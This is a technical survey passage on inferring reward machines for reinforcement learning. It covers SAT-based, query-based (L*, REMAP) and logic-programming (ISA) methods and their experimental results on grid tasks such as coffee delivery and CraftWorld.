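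However, the problem can still be hard when the machine has few states. Three-colouring is NP-complete, so by Zhang's construction it is hard to decide whether a three-state machine fits the traces if the number of labels can grow. A vocabulary of just 20 events allows about a million labels.

If the numbers of states, labels and rewards are all fixed, the search takes time polynomial in the amount of data, since a program could test every machine, but in practice there are far too many machines to test. With nine labels (eight single events and the blank) and two possible rewards, a five-state machine has 45 pairs of state and label, each with ten options for the next state and reward, which gives 10⁴⁵ machines. For ten states, the number is about 10¹¹⁷. A SAT solver is useful because a single contradiction eliminates a huge number of these at once.

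The same count shows that the amount of data is not the main bottleneck. Suppose a fixed policy generates independent traces. A machine that mispredicts more than 1% of them has a probability below 0.99^N of fitting N traces. With 10⁴⁵ candidates, about 10,800 traces are enough to be 99% certain that no such machine fits them all. For ten states, about 27,000 are enough. This guarantee covers only traces from that policy, and an agent changes its policy when it acts on a new machine. Fewer than 1% of traces may also end in success, in which case a machine could mispredict every successful trace and still have an error rate below 1%.

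In practice, how well exact methods scale depends on the encoding. Wu and colleagues timed an integer programming method on partially observable grid tasks. It took 5.3 seconds on a 3 × 3 grid with three task phases and about 5,500 seconds on a 4 × 4 grid with four phases, and it timed out on a 5 × 5 grid with five. Their state-merging method took 1.3, 3.9 and 56.1 seconds on the same three tasks. This method runs in polynomial time in the worst case, but it is guaranteed to find a minimal machine only if the traces are good enough.

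### When the office lies behind the coffee machine

Parac and colleagues describe a variant of the coffee task in which the agent can reach the office only after it has been at the coffee machine, so the trace o with reward 0 never occurs. A one-state reward machine that gives 1 for o and 0 for everything else predicts every reward correctly, and a learner that looks for the smallest machine returns it. The learned machine omits the coffee step, and the agent will never encounter a counterexample that would restore it.

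Whether this matters depends on how the reward machine is used. If the coffee machine stands in the only corridor to the office, an agent that sees its position can still learn the best route. But the learned reward machine has no intermediate state to guide the agent's exploration. Like the learned driving machine, it could also mislead a person reading it, and it would predict wrong rewards if somebody opened a second door to the office. Sensor noise can accidentally help, because a sensor that reports the office too early produces the missing trace.

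A deliberate repair is to generate negative examples, which are label sequences that the machine allows but the environment cannot produce. Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues (2024) do this with DeepSynth, a method described in *Symbolic Task Inference in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. DeepSynth uses a SAT solver to find the smallest automaton that fits the label sequences in the traces. It then lists every sequence of l consecutive labels that the automaton allows (l = 2 by default). If any of these never appears in the traces, DeepSynth forbids it and searches again, until every sequence of length l that the automaton allows also appears in the traces.

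In the office variant, this default is not enough. The successful route {}, {c}, {}, {}, {o} contains the neighbouring label pairs blank–coffee, coffee–blank, blank–blank and blank–office. The smallest automaton that allows only these pairs has three states: one for after a blank label, one for after coffee and one for the end. After a blank label, it allows the office whether or not the agent has visited the coffee machine. An automaton that tracks whether the agent has visited the coffee machine needs a fourth state, so the search stops before reaching it.

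With l = 4, DeepSynth would forbid three blanks followed by the office, because the route contains only two blanks between coffee and office. Once the agent takes one more step on that stretch, the forbidden sequence appears in the data and l has to be 5. In general, l must be at least two more than the largest number of blanks the agent has seen between the two events. But a large l would make DeepSynth forbid many possible sequences just because the agent has not tried them. Nine labels form 6,561 sequences of length four and about 3.5 billion of length ten, and most of the possible ones will be missing from the data. DeepSynth would have to revise its automaton whenever one of these turned up. Parac and colleagues also consider the choice of l difficult and dependent on the task.

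Wu and colleagues instead learn a second machine for the environment. In one task, the agent needs a key to enter a locked room, must visit the toilet there, and then earns a reward for sitting on a sofa elsewhere. The smallest reward machine records only the visit to the toilet. A separate transition machine, which predicts the agent's next observation, must record whether the agent has the key, because that determines whether the door opens. On a 25 × 25 grid, the method found a transition machine with seven states and a reward machine with two. When the researchers withheld the transition machine's state from the reward learner, the reward machine had 15 states when learned from 10,000 traces and 218 when learned from 1,000. The smallest machine consistent with the traces cannot shrink as traces are added, so the merging procedure probably failed to merge most of the 218 states. The method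 requires a deterministic environment and depends on good traces.

### Waiting for an informative trace

Even a trace that the environment allows may take very long to appear. Suppose an agent moves at random on a grid where four decorated cells end the episode, and at each stage it is equally likely to reach the cell it needs or any one of those four first. It completes each stage with probability 1/5, and a sequence of k events with probability (1/5)^k.

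| Events in order | Chance per episode | Average number of episodes until the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5 |
| 2 | 4% | 25 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 625 |
| 6 | 0.0064% | 15,625 |
| 8 | 0.00026% | 390,625 |

The model ignores distances and time limits, and a time limit would make success even rarer. If each stage gave its own reward, the agent could master one stage before exploring the next, and eight events would take about 8 × 5 = 40 episodes plus the time to learn each stage. When only the last event gives a reward, the learner has no evidence for adding a state until the first success.

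Learners that also see dead ends first learn what to avoid. Parac and colleagues observed that their first machine for the coffee task captured only the rule against breaking decorations, because a random policy breaks a decoration more often than it delivers coffee. Giving successful traces more weight made learning faster and more stable.

Hasanbeig and colleagues' method, DeepSynth, addresses the long wait for a reward. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, climb down another ladder and jump over a skull before earning any points for a key. Random exploration often reaches the second ladder but rarely the key. DeepSynth's automaton includes events that earn no points, and the agent receives a small bonus the first time it enters each automaton state in an episode. With this bonus, the agent learned to collect the key and open a door.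 Across the experiments, DeepSynth needed about a hundredth of the training iterations of deep reinforcement learning alone. The bonus can draw the agent towards useless events, so it has to stay smaller than the real reward. The researchers left the skull out of the event vocabulary because touching it ends the game and would not help the agent explore.

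## Learning by asking queries (the L* algorithm in reinforcement learning)

The 16 machines that fit the two coffee traces give different rewards for sequences the agent has not tried. A learner that chooses its own sequences can test those directly. L\*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, does this by asking a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks about a single sequence; for a reward machine, it asks which rewards the sequence earns. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete machine, and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or gives a counterexample.

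### The observation table

Two histories lead to the same machine state if every continuation earns the same rewards after both. *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* (Fisman, 2018) describes a hypothetical infinite table with a row for every history and a column for every continuation. For a finite automaton, this table has only finitely many different rows, one for each state of the minimal automaton, and finitely many columns are enough to tell them apart. L\* fills in a small part of the table, called the observation table, until it has found all the different rows.

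The learner keeps a table with test sequences as columns. It has a row for each access sequence, which is a candidate for a state, and for each access sequence extended by one label. Each cell holds the reward for the last label when the column's test sequence follows the row's sequence. The table is closed if the row of every extension matches the row of some access sequence, so that every transition leads to a known state. It is consistent if any two access sequences with equal rows still have equal rows when both are extended by the same label. Once the table is closed and consistent, each distinct row among the access sequences becomes a state.

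In the coffee task with labels c and o, the agent can deliver coffee repeatedly but needs a fresh cup each time. L\* starts with the empty history ε as its only access sequence and c and o as its tests.

| History | Reward if c follows | Reward if o follows |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 |
| o | 0 | 0 |
| c, c | 0 | 1 |
| c, o | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows take six membership queries. The row for c matches no access sequence's row, so the table is not closed. The learner makes c an access sequence and adds rows for the sequences c, c and c, o, which take four more queries. The row for c, c matches the row for c, and the rows for o and for c, o match the row for ε. The table is now closed and consistent, and the teacher confirms that the resulting two-state machine is correct. The whole run takes ten membership queries and one equivalence query.

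### Repairing a wrong hypothesis

If we add the decoration ∗, and breaking one cancels all later rewards, the same procedure takes 21 membership queries and again produces a two-state machine. In this machine, breaking a decoration only makes the agent lose its coffee. The teacher returns the counterexample ∗, c, o, for which the machine predicts a final reward of 1 although the true reward is 0.

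In Angluin's original method, the learner adds every prefix of the counterexample to its access sequences. The histories ε and ∗ then have equal rows, but appending c to each gives different rows, because only the history without ∗ earns a reward at the office. The learner repairs this inconsistency by adding the test c, o as a column, which separates ε from ∗ and produces the missing third state. The run takes 59 membership queries and two equivalence queries in total.

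The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* give a repair that needs fewer queries. The learner uses binary search to find the label at which the hypothesis goes wrong, then adds one access sequence and one test. This reduces the total for this example to 37 membership queries.

### Why queries avoid the hard search

For Mealy machines, Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, quote a bound of

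O(|I|² + |I| · m · n²)

queries, where |I| is the number of labels, n is the number of states in the true machine, and m is the length of the longest counterexample. Ignoring the constant factor, nine labels, four states and counterexamples of length ten give 1,521 queries. Trying every sequence of length seven would take 4.8 million. The number of labels matters, though: if all 256 combinations of OfficeWorld's eight events count as labels, the same formula gives about 106,000.

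When the traces have gaps, a passive learner has to guess whether two histories lead to the same state, whereas L\* makes a query to find out. The version with binary search adds a state only when tests distinguish it from every existing state, so it never has to undo a decision and never has more than the n states of the minimal machine. Each counterexample adds at least one state, so this version needs at most n equivalence queries.

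Fisman reports Angluin's proofs that neither membership queries nor equivalence queries alone allow learning in polynomial time. Consider a task that gives a reward only after one particular sequence of six labels. With nine possible labels, there are 531,441 such sequences, and a learner with only membership queries might have to try nearly all of them. A teacher who answers an equivalence query gives the learner the right sequence as a counterexample. Much of the speed of L\* therefore comes from counterexamples that the teacher supplies, whereas an agent in an environment has to find its own.

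### Producing a chosen sequence

An agent can answer a membership query only by making the sequence happen, which may be unlikely or impossible. If breaking a decoration ends the episode, 19 of the 37 queries in the example above include events after the episode has ended, so the agent cannot answer them.

In Gaon and Brafman's method, the agent follows the queried sequence for as long as it can. When the trace deviates, the agent explores as usual until the episode ends, and the learning algorithm still uses that experience. After k failed attempts, the agent records the sequence as unrewarded. Their proof that the policy becomes optimal assumes that the agent eventually produces every queried sequence, so it doesn't cover impossible sequences or the limit of k attempts.

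When rewards are rare, "no reward" is usually the right guess, and it can even help. If the office lies behind the coffee machine, the agent can never produce o alone, and recording o as unrewarded keeps the coffee step that a learner of minimal consistent machines would drop. But the guess can also introduce errors. If the agent fails to produce c, o, c, o within k attempts in the task with decorations, the row for c, o becomes identical to the row for ∗, and the learned machine predicts no reward for any delivery after the first.

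Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*, train the agent to produce the sequence. For each query, their algorithm, AFRAI-RL, builds a temporary reward machine that gives a reward of 1 each time the agent brings about the next label in the sequence. The agent learns from these artificial rewards in a separate table of Q-values, so they don't affect its values for the real task. But the temporary machine does not penalise other events in between. For the query c, o, an agent that collects the mail on the way still receives both artificial rewards, even though its trace c, m, o does not answer the query.

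AFRAI-RL also gives up eventually, after 500 episodes in the experiments, and records a negative answer. It keeps a list of these answers and corrects the observation table if a sequence on it occurs later. An agent that happened to make a second delivery would correct the mistake about c, o, c, o. The convergence theorem depends on such corrections and requires the same exponentially long episodes as the theorem for JIRP.

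Rens and colleagues avoid much of the trial and error by assuming that the agent already knows the environment's transition probabilities and lacks only the reward function. The agent can then plan how to produce a queried label sequence using Storm, a program that analyses random systems. Storm works on pairs of the environment state and the number of queried labels produced so far. It finds either the strategy with the highest probability of completing the sequence or the one with the lowest expected number of steps, counting restarts, which is the option used in the experiments. If a strategy succeeds in 10% of attempts, 44 attempts are enough to produce the sequence with 99% probability. If the sequence is impossible, the highest probability is 0, and the agent can establish this before it takes a step.

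Their method also assumes that blank labels never change the machine's state. Queries can therefore omit blanks, but the method can't learn machines like the one that rewarded reaching the office after an odd number of blank labels. The agent must also be able to reset the environment at any time.

### Searching for a counterexample

All three systems replace the equivalence query with the loop used in JIRP, in which the agent acts on its hypothesis machine until a reward contradicts it. Gaon and Brafman first check the stored traces, which may already contain a counterexample. As in JIRP, the agent is slow to find places where the hypothesis predicts too little reward.

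Rens and colleagues add a safeguard in which a domain expert states an average reward per step that a good policy should reach. If the hypothesis machine predicts that even its best policy will fall short of this value, the machine must be wrong, and the agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample. The researchers prove that, if the expert's value is achievable, the agent will eventually hold a hypothesis that predicts at least this much. When the agent acts on that hypothesis, it either earns the predicted average in the long run or finds a counterexample. A value set too low may leave the agent with an incomplete machine and a mediocre policy, and the agent will search forever if the value is unachievable.

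The experiments tested the method in three small grid environments where each action fails 5% of the time. In the first, the agent obtains a treasure map, buys equipment or hires a guide, collects the treasure and sells it to a jeweller. In the second, a robot asks the people in two offices whether they want mail or a doughnut, then has to deliver the right item to the right person. The third, called the Cube problem, is a 5 × 5 grid with two cells marked a and two marked b.

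| Task | Membership queries | Counterexamples while acting on a hypothesis | Best average reward | Expert's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure hunt | 835 | 509 | 9.884 | 9 |
| Office robot | 6,060 | 152 | 0.383 | 0.3 |
| Cube | 850 | 248 | 0.1624 | 0.15 |

The agent learned the correct machines. For the office robot, the learned machine was smaller than the one the researchers had written, because L\* merged two pairs of states that they had kept separate. The counterexample counts are puzzling. The treasure hunt used 509, but in theory L\* needs at most one per state, and a hunt with four stages does not need hundreds of states. Most of those counterexamples therefore cannot have revealed a new state.

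The method also earned far more reward than a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values. But this comparison provides little evidence about L\* itself, because the network received only a count of past observations, without their order, and was not given the transition probabilities.

### Comparing sequences instead of scoring them

People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to give each a number. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) therefore replaces membership queries with preference queries. The learner presents two label sequences, and the teacher says which has the higher value or that their values are equal. For a reward machine, the value of a sequence is the reward for its last label.

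The REMAP algorithm enters a variable in each cell of the observation table because the correct number is unknown. It sorts the sequences by asking for comparisons, and whenever two are equal, it replaces their variables with a single one. This step, called unification, leaves at most as many variables as there are possible rewards.

In the ten-query coffee example, the sequences "c, o" and "c, c, o" end with a delivery, and the other eight end with no reward. The comparisons reduce the table to two variables, x and y, with x < y. This is enough to tell which rows are equal, so the learner can check whether the table is closed and consistent and work out the states and transitions. A constraint solver then chooses the numbers. If the possible rewards are 0 and 1, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1. If a reward of 10 is also possible, there are three solutions, and the solver may pick the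 wrong one. If it does, the teacher returns a counterexample with its true reward, which fixes the value of one of the variables.

REMAP builds a Moore machine, whose output depends only on the state it has reached, and converts it into a reward machine. If the teacher answers equivalence queries exactly, REMAP always finds the minimal Moore machine. It needs at most n + r − 1 equivalence queries, where n is the number of states and r is the number of possible rewards. For a fixed set of labels, it makes O(mn² ln(mn²)) preference queries, and the logarithm comes from the sorting.

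The teacher can also answer an equivalence query approximately by testing the hypothesis on random sequences. For the k-th equivalence query, it must test at least (1/ε)(ln(1/d) + k ln 2) sequences to ensure, with probability at least 1 − d, that the final machine is wrong on at most a fraction ε of such sequences. With ε = d = 0.01, this is 530 sequences for the first query. As with passive learning, the guarantee applies only to the distribution that produced the test sequences.

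Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on 14 tasks from OfficeWorld and CraftWorld, a grid in which the agent collects materials and makes tools. With exact equivalence queries, REMAP learned every machine correctly. With random tests instead, they ran it 100 times per task, and the proportion of correct machines approached 100% as the number of tests grew. The number of comparisons was close to 0.2114 · N ln N, where N is the number of different sequences in the table. For 1,000 sequences, that is about 1,460 comparisons, while L\* needs 1,000 membership queries.

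With preference queries, no one has to produce a sequence, because the teacher can compare two descriptions. But the teacher in these experiments was a program that had the true machine and never contradicted itself. A person would tire long before the thousandth comparison and might judge by a different standard. For example, one sequence might contain two coffee deliveries followed by a blank label, and another a single delivery at the end. Most people would probably prefer the first, but REMAP needs the teacher to prefer the second, because only that one ends with a reward.

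### Reducing the number of queries with advice

A user often knows something about a task without knowing the whole machine. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (Fica and Otop, 2025) lets the user express this knowledge as rewrite rules. For example, the rule cc → c means that fetching coffee twice in a row has the same effect as fetching it once. Before a membership query reaches the teacher, the algorithm simplifies the sequence with the rules and looks for a stored answer. In the ten-query run, this rule lets the algorithm answer three queries itself (c, c; c, c, c; and c, c, o), leaving seven for the teacher.

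Rules for Mealy machines must preserve the last output as well as the state. The rule oo → o is wrong because it preserves only the state. An agent that starts with coffee has none after either one or two visits to the office, but it earns 1 on the first visit and 0 on the second. Fica and Otop warn that wrong advice can prevent the algorithm from learning the target at all.

The rules can also reduce the number of equivalence queries. If the hypothesis gives different outputs for two sequences that are equivalent under a rule, one of them must be a counterexample, and a single membership query shows which. When the target combined two independent random automata, rules allowing their events to be swapped reduced membership queries by 64% and equivalence queries by 98% on average. In one case with 255 states, equivalence queries fell from 153 to 6. A rule that repeating one particular event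 has no further effect reduced membership queries by only 5% and equivalence queries by 15% on average. In 16 of 100 cases with that rule, membership queries increased because the counterexamples happened to be less informative.

Fica and Otop did not test the method on reinforcement learning. Reducing the number of equivalence queries would be especially useful there, because each one can require a long search for a counterexample. A task with two independent parts, such as delivering coffee and delivering mail, would be a natural candidate. The agent would still have to produce the sequences whose answers could not be determined from the rules.

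### When active learning beats passive fitting

Gaon and Brafman compared L\* with evidence-driven state merging, a passive method that merges the best-supported pairs of states first. They combined each with two reinforcement learning algorithms, Q-learning and R-max. R-max estimates the transition probabilities and treats unfamiliar actions as highly rewarding until it has tried them often enough.

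The first environment was a set of slot machine arms. In one task, the agent earned a reward for playing arm 1 four times in a row and then arm 3. L\* did much better than state merging. A query here is just a list of actions, so the agent can produce any short sequence on its first attempt.

The second environment was a 5 × 5 grid in which a robot cleans two stains and puts two pieces of fruit in a basket. Each move has a 40% chance of taking the robot sideways, and cleaning, picking and putting fail at the same rate. The automaton reads environment states rather than a few event labels, so there are many possible sequences, and the agent rarely produces any particular one. When picking fruit earned a reward only after both stains were clean, L\* made no significant progress in 25 million steps. It slowly built a large automaton that overfitted the map, while state merging with R-max reached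 a good policy after about 8 million steps.

The result was reversed under a different reward, which required the robot to move right twice immediately before picking fruit. L\* led to an optimal policy after about 10 million steps, while state merging got stuck on a worse one. The length of the relevant history probably explains the difference. The fruit-picking condition depends on three consecutive actions, so short queries can reveal it, whereas cleaning the stains may take most of an episode. The researchers also helped state merging by shortening its traces, limiting the number of unrewarded ones, and making it try again if its automaton had more than 20 states.

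Xu and colleagues compared AFRAI-RL with JIRP, using the SAT solver, on five tasks with ten runs each. The agent's automaton read event labels, and the agent slipped to one side or the other 10% of the time.

| Task | AFRAI-RL optimal after | JIRP optimal after | Training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a, b, a, c | 0.2 million steps | not reached | 1 million |
| Visit b, c, a, then repeat | 1.8 million | not reached | 2 million |
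| Visit c, b, a, b, c, a | 4.0 million | 4.5 million | 6 million |
| Make a hammer (five stages) | 190,000 | not reached | 400,000 |
| Make a spear (five stages) | 170,000 | not reached | 250,000 |

AFRAI-RL was faster every time, but the margin is uncertain. The paper's introduction puts its smallest advantage at 88.8%, apparently because 4.0 million is about 89% of 4.5 million, but that is a saving of only 11%. On the other four tasks, training stopped before JIRP had found an optimal policy, so nobody knows how much longer it would have needed. JIRP's failure on the first task is also surprising, since it typically solved a similar task well within a million steps in Neider and colleagues' experiments, so differences in the setup may account for part of the gap.

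The comparisons favour L\* when the vocabulary is small, the relevant histories are short and the agent can reliably cause the events in a query. A simulator that is easy to reset helps with all three conditions. An agent with only a fixed log of past episodes cannot ask queries, so Wu and colleagues consider passive learning more important in practice where interaction is limited. Gaon and Brafman suggest, but did not test, a compromise that keeps the state-merging learner and directs the agent's exploration towards traces that would help the learner decide which states to merge.

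## Learning subgoal automata as logic programs (ISA)

The SAT encoding behind JIRP has a separate entry for every pair of machine state and label, and OfficeWorld's eight events form 256 labels. ISA (Induction of Subgoal Automata) instead puts a short logical formula on each edge of the automaton, such as "coffee and not office". Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues introduced the method in *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Furelos-Blanco and colleagues made the search faster and tested it on more tasks in a longer 2020 paper.

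### Logic programs and how to learn them

ISA writes its automata in answer set programming, a language in which a program consists of facts and rules. Here is a complete program:

```
coffee.
delivered :- coffee, not broken.
```

The first line is a fact, and the second is a rule in which ":-" means "if" and the comma means "and". The condition "not broken" holds when nothing in the program makes "broken" true. Nothing does here, so the program's solution, called an answer set, is {coffee, delivered}. Adding the fact "broken" changes the answer set to {coffee, broken}. Some programs have several answer sets. For example, the program with the rules "p :- not q" and "q :- not p" has the answer sets {p} and {q}.

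Inductive logic programming works in the opposite direction. The learner receives some background rules, a list of rules it may use, and examples of what should follow, and it searches for rules that produce the right results. ISA uses a system called ILASP for this. Suppose the examples are:

- Given coffee, "delivered" must follow.
- Given coffee and broken, "delivered" must not follow.
- Given no facts, "delivered" must not follow.

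The rule "delivered :- coffee" fails the second example, and "delivered :- not broken" fails the third. The rule with both conditions covers all three. If several sets of rules cover the examples, ILASP returns the shortest set. ISA requires the rules to cover every example. Parac and colleagues later attached penalties to examples so the learner could leave doubtful ones uncovered.

### The coffee automaton as a program

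In ISA, the four-state automaton for the coffee task has five edges, and u₁ again means "has coffee":

| From | To | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| u₀ | u₁ | c and not o |
| u₀ | accepting | c and o |
| u₀ | rejecting | ∗ and not c |
| u₁ | accepting | o |
| u₁ | rejecting | ∗ and not o |

If no formula holds, the automaton stays in its current state. Some events are negated only to keep the automaton deterministic. Whenever two edges lead from one state to different states, some event must appear in one formula and its negation in the other, so that no label can satisfy both.

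The edge from u₀ to u₁ becomes one fact and two rules (the name "blocked" replaces a symbol in the original):

```
edge(u0, u1, 1).
blocked(u0, u1, 1, T) :- not obs(c, T), step(T).
blocked(u0, u1, 1, T) :- obs(o, T), step(T).
```

The fact means that the edge exists, and the number 1 distinguishes it from any other edge between the same two states. The rules block the edge at step T if the agent does not observe coffee or does observe the office. Describing when an edge is blocked keeps the rules short because each condition gets its own rule. Describing when the edge can be taken would put all the conditions into one rule, and ILASP requires a limit on rule length to be set in advance.

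A trace is a list of facts. The successful trip {}, {c}, {}, {}, {o} becomes step(0) to step(4), obs(c, 1), obs(o, 4) and last(4). The background rules then run the automaton:

1. At step 0, the automaton is in u₀.
2. An edge is open at a step if it exists and no rule blocks it.
3. If an edge from the current state is open, the automaton follows it. Otherwise it stays.
4. If the last step leads to the accepting state, "accept" follows. If it leads to the rejecting state, "reject" follows.

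At step 0 the agent observes nothing, which blocks every edge. At step 1 it observes coffee but no office, so only the edge to u₁ is open. The automaton stays in u₁ while the next two labels are empty. At step 4 the agent observes the office, which opens the edge to the accepting state, so the program yields "accept".

Each stored trace is one example for ILASP. A trace that reached the goal must yield "accept" and not "reject", a dead-end trace must yield "reject" and not "accept", and an incomplete trace must yield neither. For example, an incomplete trace in which the agent enters the office without coffee rules out any automaton that accepts on the first office visit. The background rules are fixed, so ILASP only has to find the edges and the conditions that block them.

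### Formulas compared with a table of labels

With four states, eight events and at most one edge from any state to another, ILASP chooses among 6 possible edges and 96 possible blocking rules. The coffee automaton uses 5 of the edges and 9 of the rules. A SAT encoding that allows every label needs 4,096 variables for the transitions alone.

A formula also generalises across labels. "c and not o" holds for 64 of the 256 labels, including {c, m}, where coffee and mail share a cell. The shortest set of rules includes a condition on mail only if a trace requires it, so the automaton handles {c, m} correctly the first time it occurs. In a table, {c, m} and {c} are unrelated entries, and the solver may fill in either one arbitrarily until a trace contains it. The diagrams in the JIRP paper show formulas, but the JIRP team confirmed to Furelos-Blanco and colleagues that the learned transitions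 carry sets of events and that the formulas only simplify the drawing.

ISA needs a limit on the number of edges from one state to another, so unlike a table, it can't represent every transition function. For the task "fetch coffee or mail, then go to the office", a limit of two edges gives an automaton with four states. A limit of one requires a fifth, because each alternative needs its own intermediate state. With a limit of one, ISA can't represent a task that either of two unrelated events completes, however many states it adds.

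### Ruling out renamed copies

The names of an automaton's intermediate states are interchangeable. An automaton for visiting A, B, C and D in order has three intermediate states, so every candidate has 3! = 6 copies that differ only in state names. With six intermediate states, there are 720. If no automaton of a given size fits the traces, the solver may have to reject every copy separately.

Symmetry breaking leaves only one copy in the search. ISA puts the events in a fixed order, which also orders the formulas, and sorts the edges leaving each state by their formulas. It then numbers the states in the order a breadth-first search from u₀ reaches them, first those one edge away, then those two edges away, and so on. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that every automaton has exactly one such numbering. Constraints in the logic program enforce this numbering during the search, so the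 solver never has to generate the other copies.

The 2019 version used a weaker rule that required every trace to pass through states in increasing order. In the task of delivering both coffee and mail, no trace passes through both "has only coffee" and "has only mail", so the solver could still swap these two states.

### Acting and relearning

ISA starts with the initial, accepting and rejecting states and no edges. It then follows the same loop as JIRP, adding a state only when no automaton of the current size covers all the traces. The result has the fewest states possible under the limit on edges.

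The first search starts only after the agent has reached the goal once. Without this delay, the learner kept refining the paths to the rejecting state in tasks with many dead ends.

ISA relearns only finitely many times if the true automaton is within ISA's limits on states and edges. As with JIRP, this is because there are finitely many candidates and the learner never returns to one that a counterexample has ruled out. The proof does not bound the number of episodes.

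The agent can use the automaton with QRM or with a hierarchical method that learns one policy for each formula and a controller that chooses among them. When the automaton changes, QRM in this implementation discards everything it has learned, while the hierarchical method keeps its policies for formulas such as "c and not o" and relearns only the controller. But the hierarchical method may miss the best route. If there are two coffee machines, its coffee policy goes to the nearer one even when the other is on the way to the office.

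Extra rewards for moving towards the accepting state speed up learning in the grids, but their effect depends on how distance is measured. The bonus for moving from state u to u′ is γΦ(u′) − Φ(u), where Φ(u) is the number of states minus the distance from u to the accepting state. The coffee automaton has a direct edge from u₀ to the accepting state for cells that contain both coffee and an office, so u₀ and u₁ are both one edge away by the shortest path. With γ = 0.99, the bonus for collecting coffee is then 0.99 × 3 − 3 = −0.03. Using the longest path without cycles instead makes the bonus 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97. QRM learned faster with the longest-path measure in the coffee task and in the task with coffee and mail.

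### Learned and hand-written automata

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested ISA in three environments, with 20 runs per setting and a two-hour limit on each search. They used 50 random grids at a time in OfficeWorld and 100 grids of 39 × 39 cells in CraftWorld. In WaterWorld, the agent moves continuously in a box of coloured balls, must touch certain colours in order, and uses neural networks instead of tables of Q-values. The table gives averages for the hierarchical method with extra rewards.

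| Task | States | Traces needed | Total solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 4 | 9 | 0.4 s |
| Coffee and mail | 6 | 29 | 19 s |
| Visit A, B, C, D | 6 | 55 | 163 s |
| CraftWorld: get gold | 6 | 31 | 61 s |
| CraftWorld: make an axe | 7 | 47 | 2,990 s |
| CraftWorld: get a gem | 8 | 117 | 6,179 s |
| WaterWorld: red, green, blue | 4 | 27 | 4 s |
| WaterWorld: red, green, blue, cyan | 5 | 61 | 112 s |

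On most tasks, agents that learned their automata eventually earned about as much reward as agents with hand-written ones. They sometimes took longer, especially on the task of visiting A, B, C and D, where they had to relearn the automaton several times. The gap was wider on the hardest CraftWorld tasks, because some automaton searches timed out and those runs counted as zero reward. This happened in 4 of 20 runs for the axe task and 9 of 20 for the gem task. The averages in the table exclude these runs, so they understate the difficulty.

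Few of the traces ISA used reached the goal. For the four-place task, it used an average of 1.6 goal traces, 15 dead-end traces and 38 incomplete traces. In the grid environments, the number of goal traces was roughly the number of different routes to the accepting state. The other traces mostly ruled out wrong versions of those routes.

The solver times depend heavily on restrictions that suit these tasks. By default, ISA allows no cycles and only one edge from any state to another. It also compresses traces by deleting blank labels and immediate repetitions. The next table shows the effect of changing one setting at a time.

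| Setting | Coffee and mail | Visit A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 19 s | 163 s |
| No symmetry breaking | 277 s | 1,070 s |
| Cycles allowed | 775 s | 1,962 s |
| Two edges allowed between states | 2,253 s (5 of 20 runs timed out) | 19 of 20 runs timed out |
| No trace compression | 9,315 s | all runs timed out |
| Only the relevant events | 1.5 s | 9 s |

Compression reduced the average trace for coffee and mail from 78 labels to 4. It also excludes machines that count blank labels, like the odd-number machine that fitted the first coffee traces. But it makes tasks such as "observe coffee twice in a row" impossible to learn. Banning cycles can also make a task harder to learn. In a variant where stepping on a decoration makes the agent drop its coffee, the automaton needs a cycle back to the initial state. ISA learned it in 0.6 seconds with cycles allowed, but found an automaton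 in only 10 of 20 runs without them, because it needed extra states for every time the agent had dropped its coffee. By setting these restrictions, the user supplies part of the task's structure.

Training on many grids also helps avoid learning an automaton that is too small. If the office lies behind the coffee machine in one grid, a varied set is likely to include another grid where the agent can reach the office without passing the coffee machine. Variety does not help if the vocabulary includes an event meaning "the task is complete", because the smallest automaton then uses only that event and ignores the coffee in every grid.

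### Machines that call other machines

Ardon, Parac and colleagues (2025), in *FORM*, give the number of blocking rules available to ILASP as

(|U| − 2) · (|U| − 1) · k · 2|P|

where |U| is the number of states, k is the maximum number of edges from one state to another, and |P| is the number of events. Going from four states to eight raises this from 96 to 672 with eight events and k = 1, and the solver has to search through combinations of these rules.

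One way to keep |U| small is to divide a task among several machines. In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2022) let an edge call another machine. The calling machine waits until the called one reaches its accepting state, then moves to its own next state. A stack records where to resume, and no machine may call itself, even indirectly. In their version of CraftWorld, for example, the main machine for making a book calls the machines for paper and leather in either order, then waits for one more event.

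Every hierarchy has an equivalent single machine, called a flat machine, but the flat machine can be exponentially larger. Suppose the lowest machine waits for two events and each machine above it calls the one below twice. Ten such machines, with three states each, describe a sequence of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 events, for which a flat machine needs 1,025 states.

The agent learns the simple tasks first. Once it performs well enough on them, harder tasks become available, and ILASP learns a machine for each new task that can call the machines already learned. The agent also explores by carrying out randomly chosen subtasks it has already learned. In a grid with four rooms and lava, an agent limited to single moves needed 128 times as many episodes to collect the first successful traces for the task of getting a bucket of milk. In open grids without lava, where successes were easy to find, exploring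 with subtasks helped much less.

Learning the milk machine took 1.5 seconds when the machine could call the existing bucket machine. The same learner took 3.2 seconds to learn the flat machine, while JIRP took 17.1 seconds and DeepSynth took 326. JIRP found the same four-state machine as ISA's method. Its extra time cannot come from a table of 256 labels, because labels in this environment contain at most one event. DeepSynth's machines averaged 13 states and 93 edges because it also learned which events happened to follow one another.

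The saving on this small task is modest. Hierarchies help more on larger tasks, where learning a flat machine was often infeasible. With a hierarchy, learning the machines for all 13 CraftWorld tasks took about 1,000 to 1,600 seconds in total. But someone has to choose a set of tasks that build on one another and specify the level of each. A growing library of machines also slows the solver, because each edge could call more machines. Restricting the library to the machines each task needed made learning five to seven times faster in CraftWorld.

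### Formulas about groups of objects

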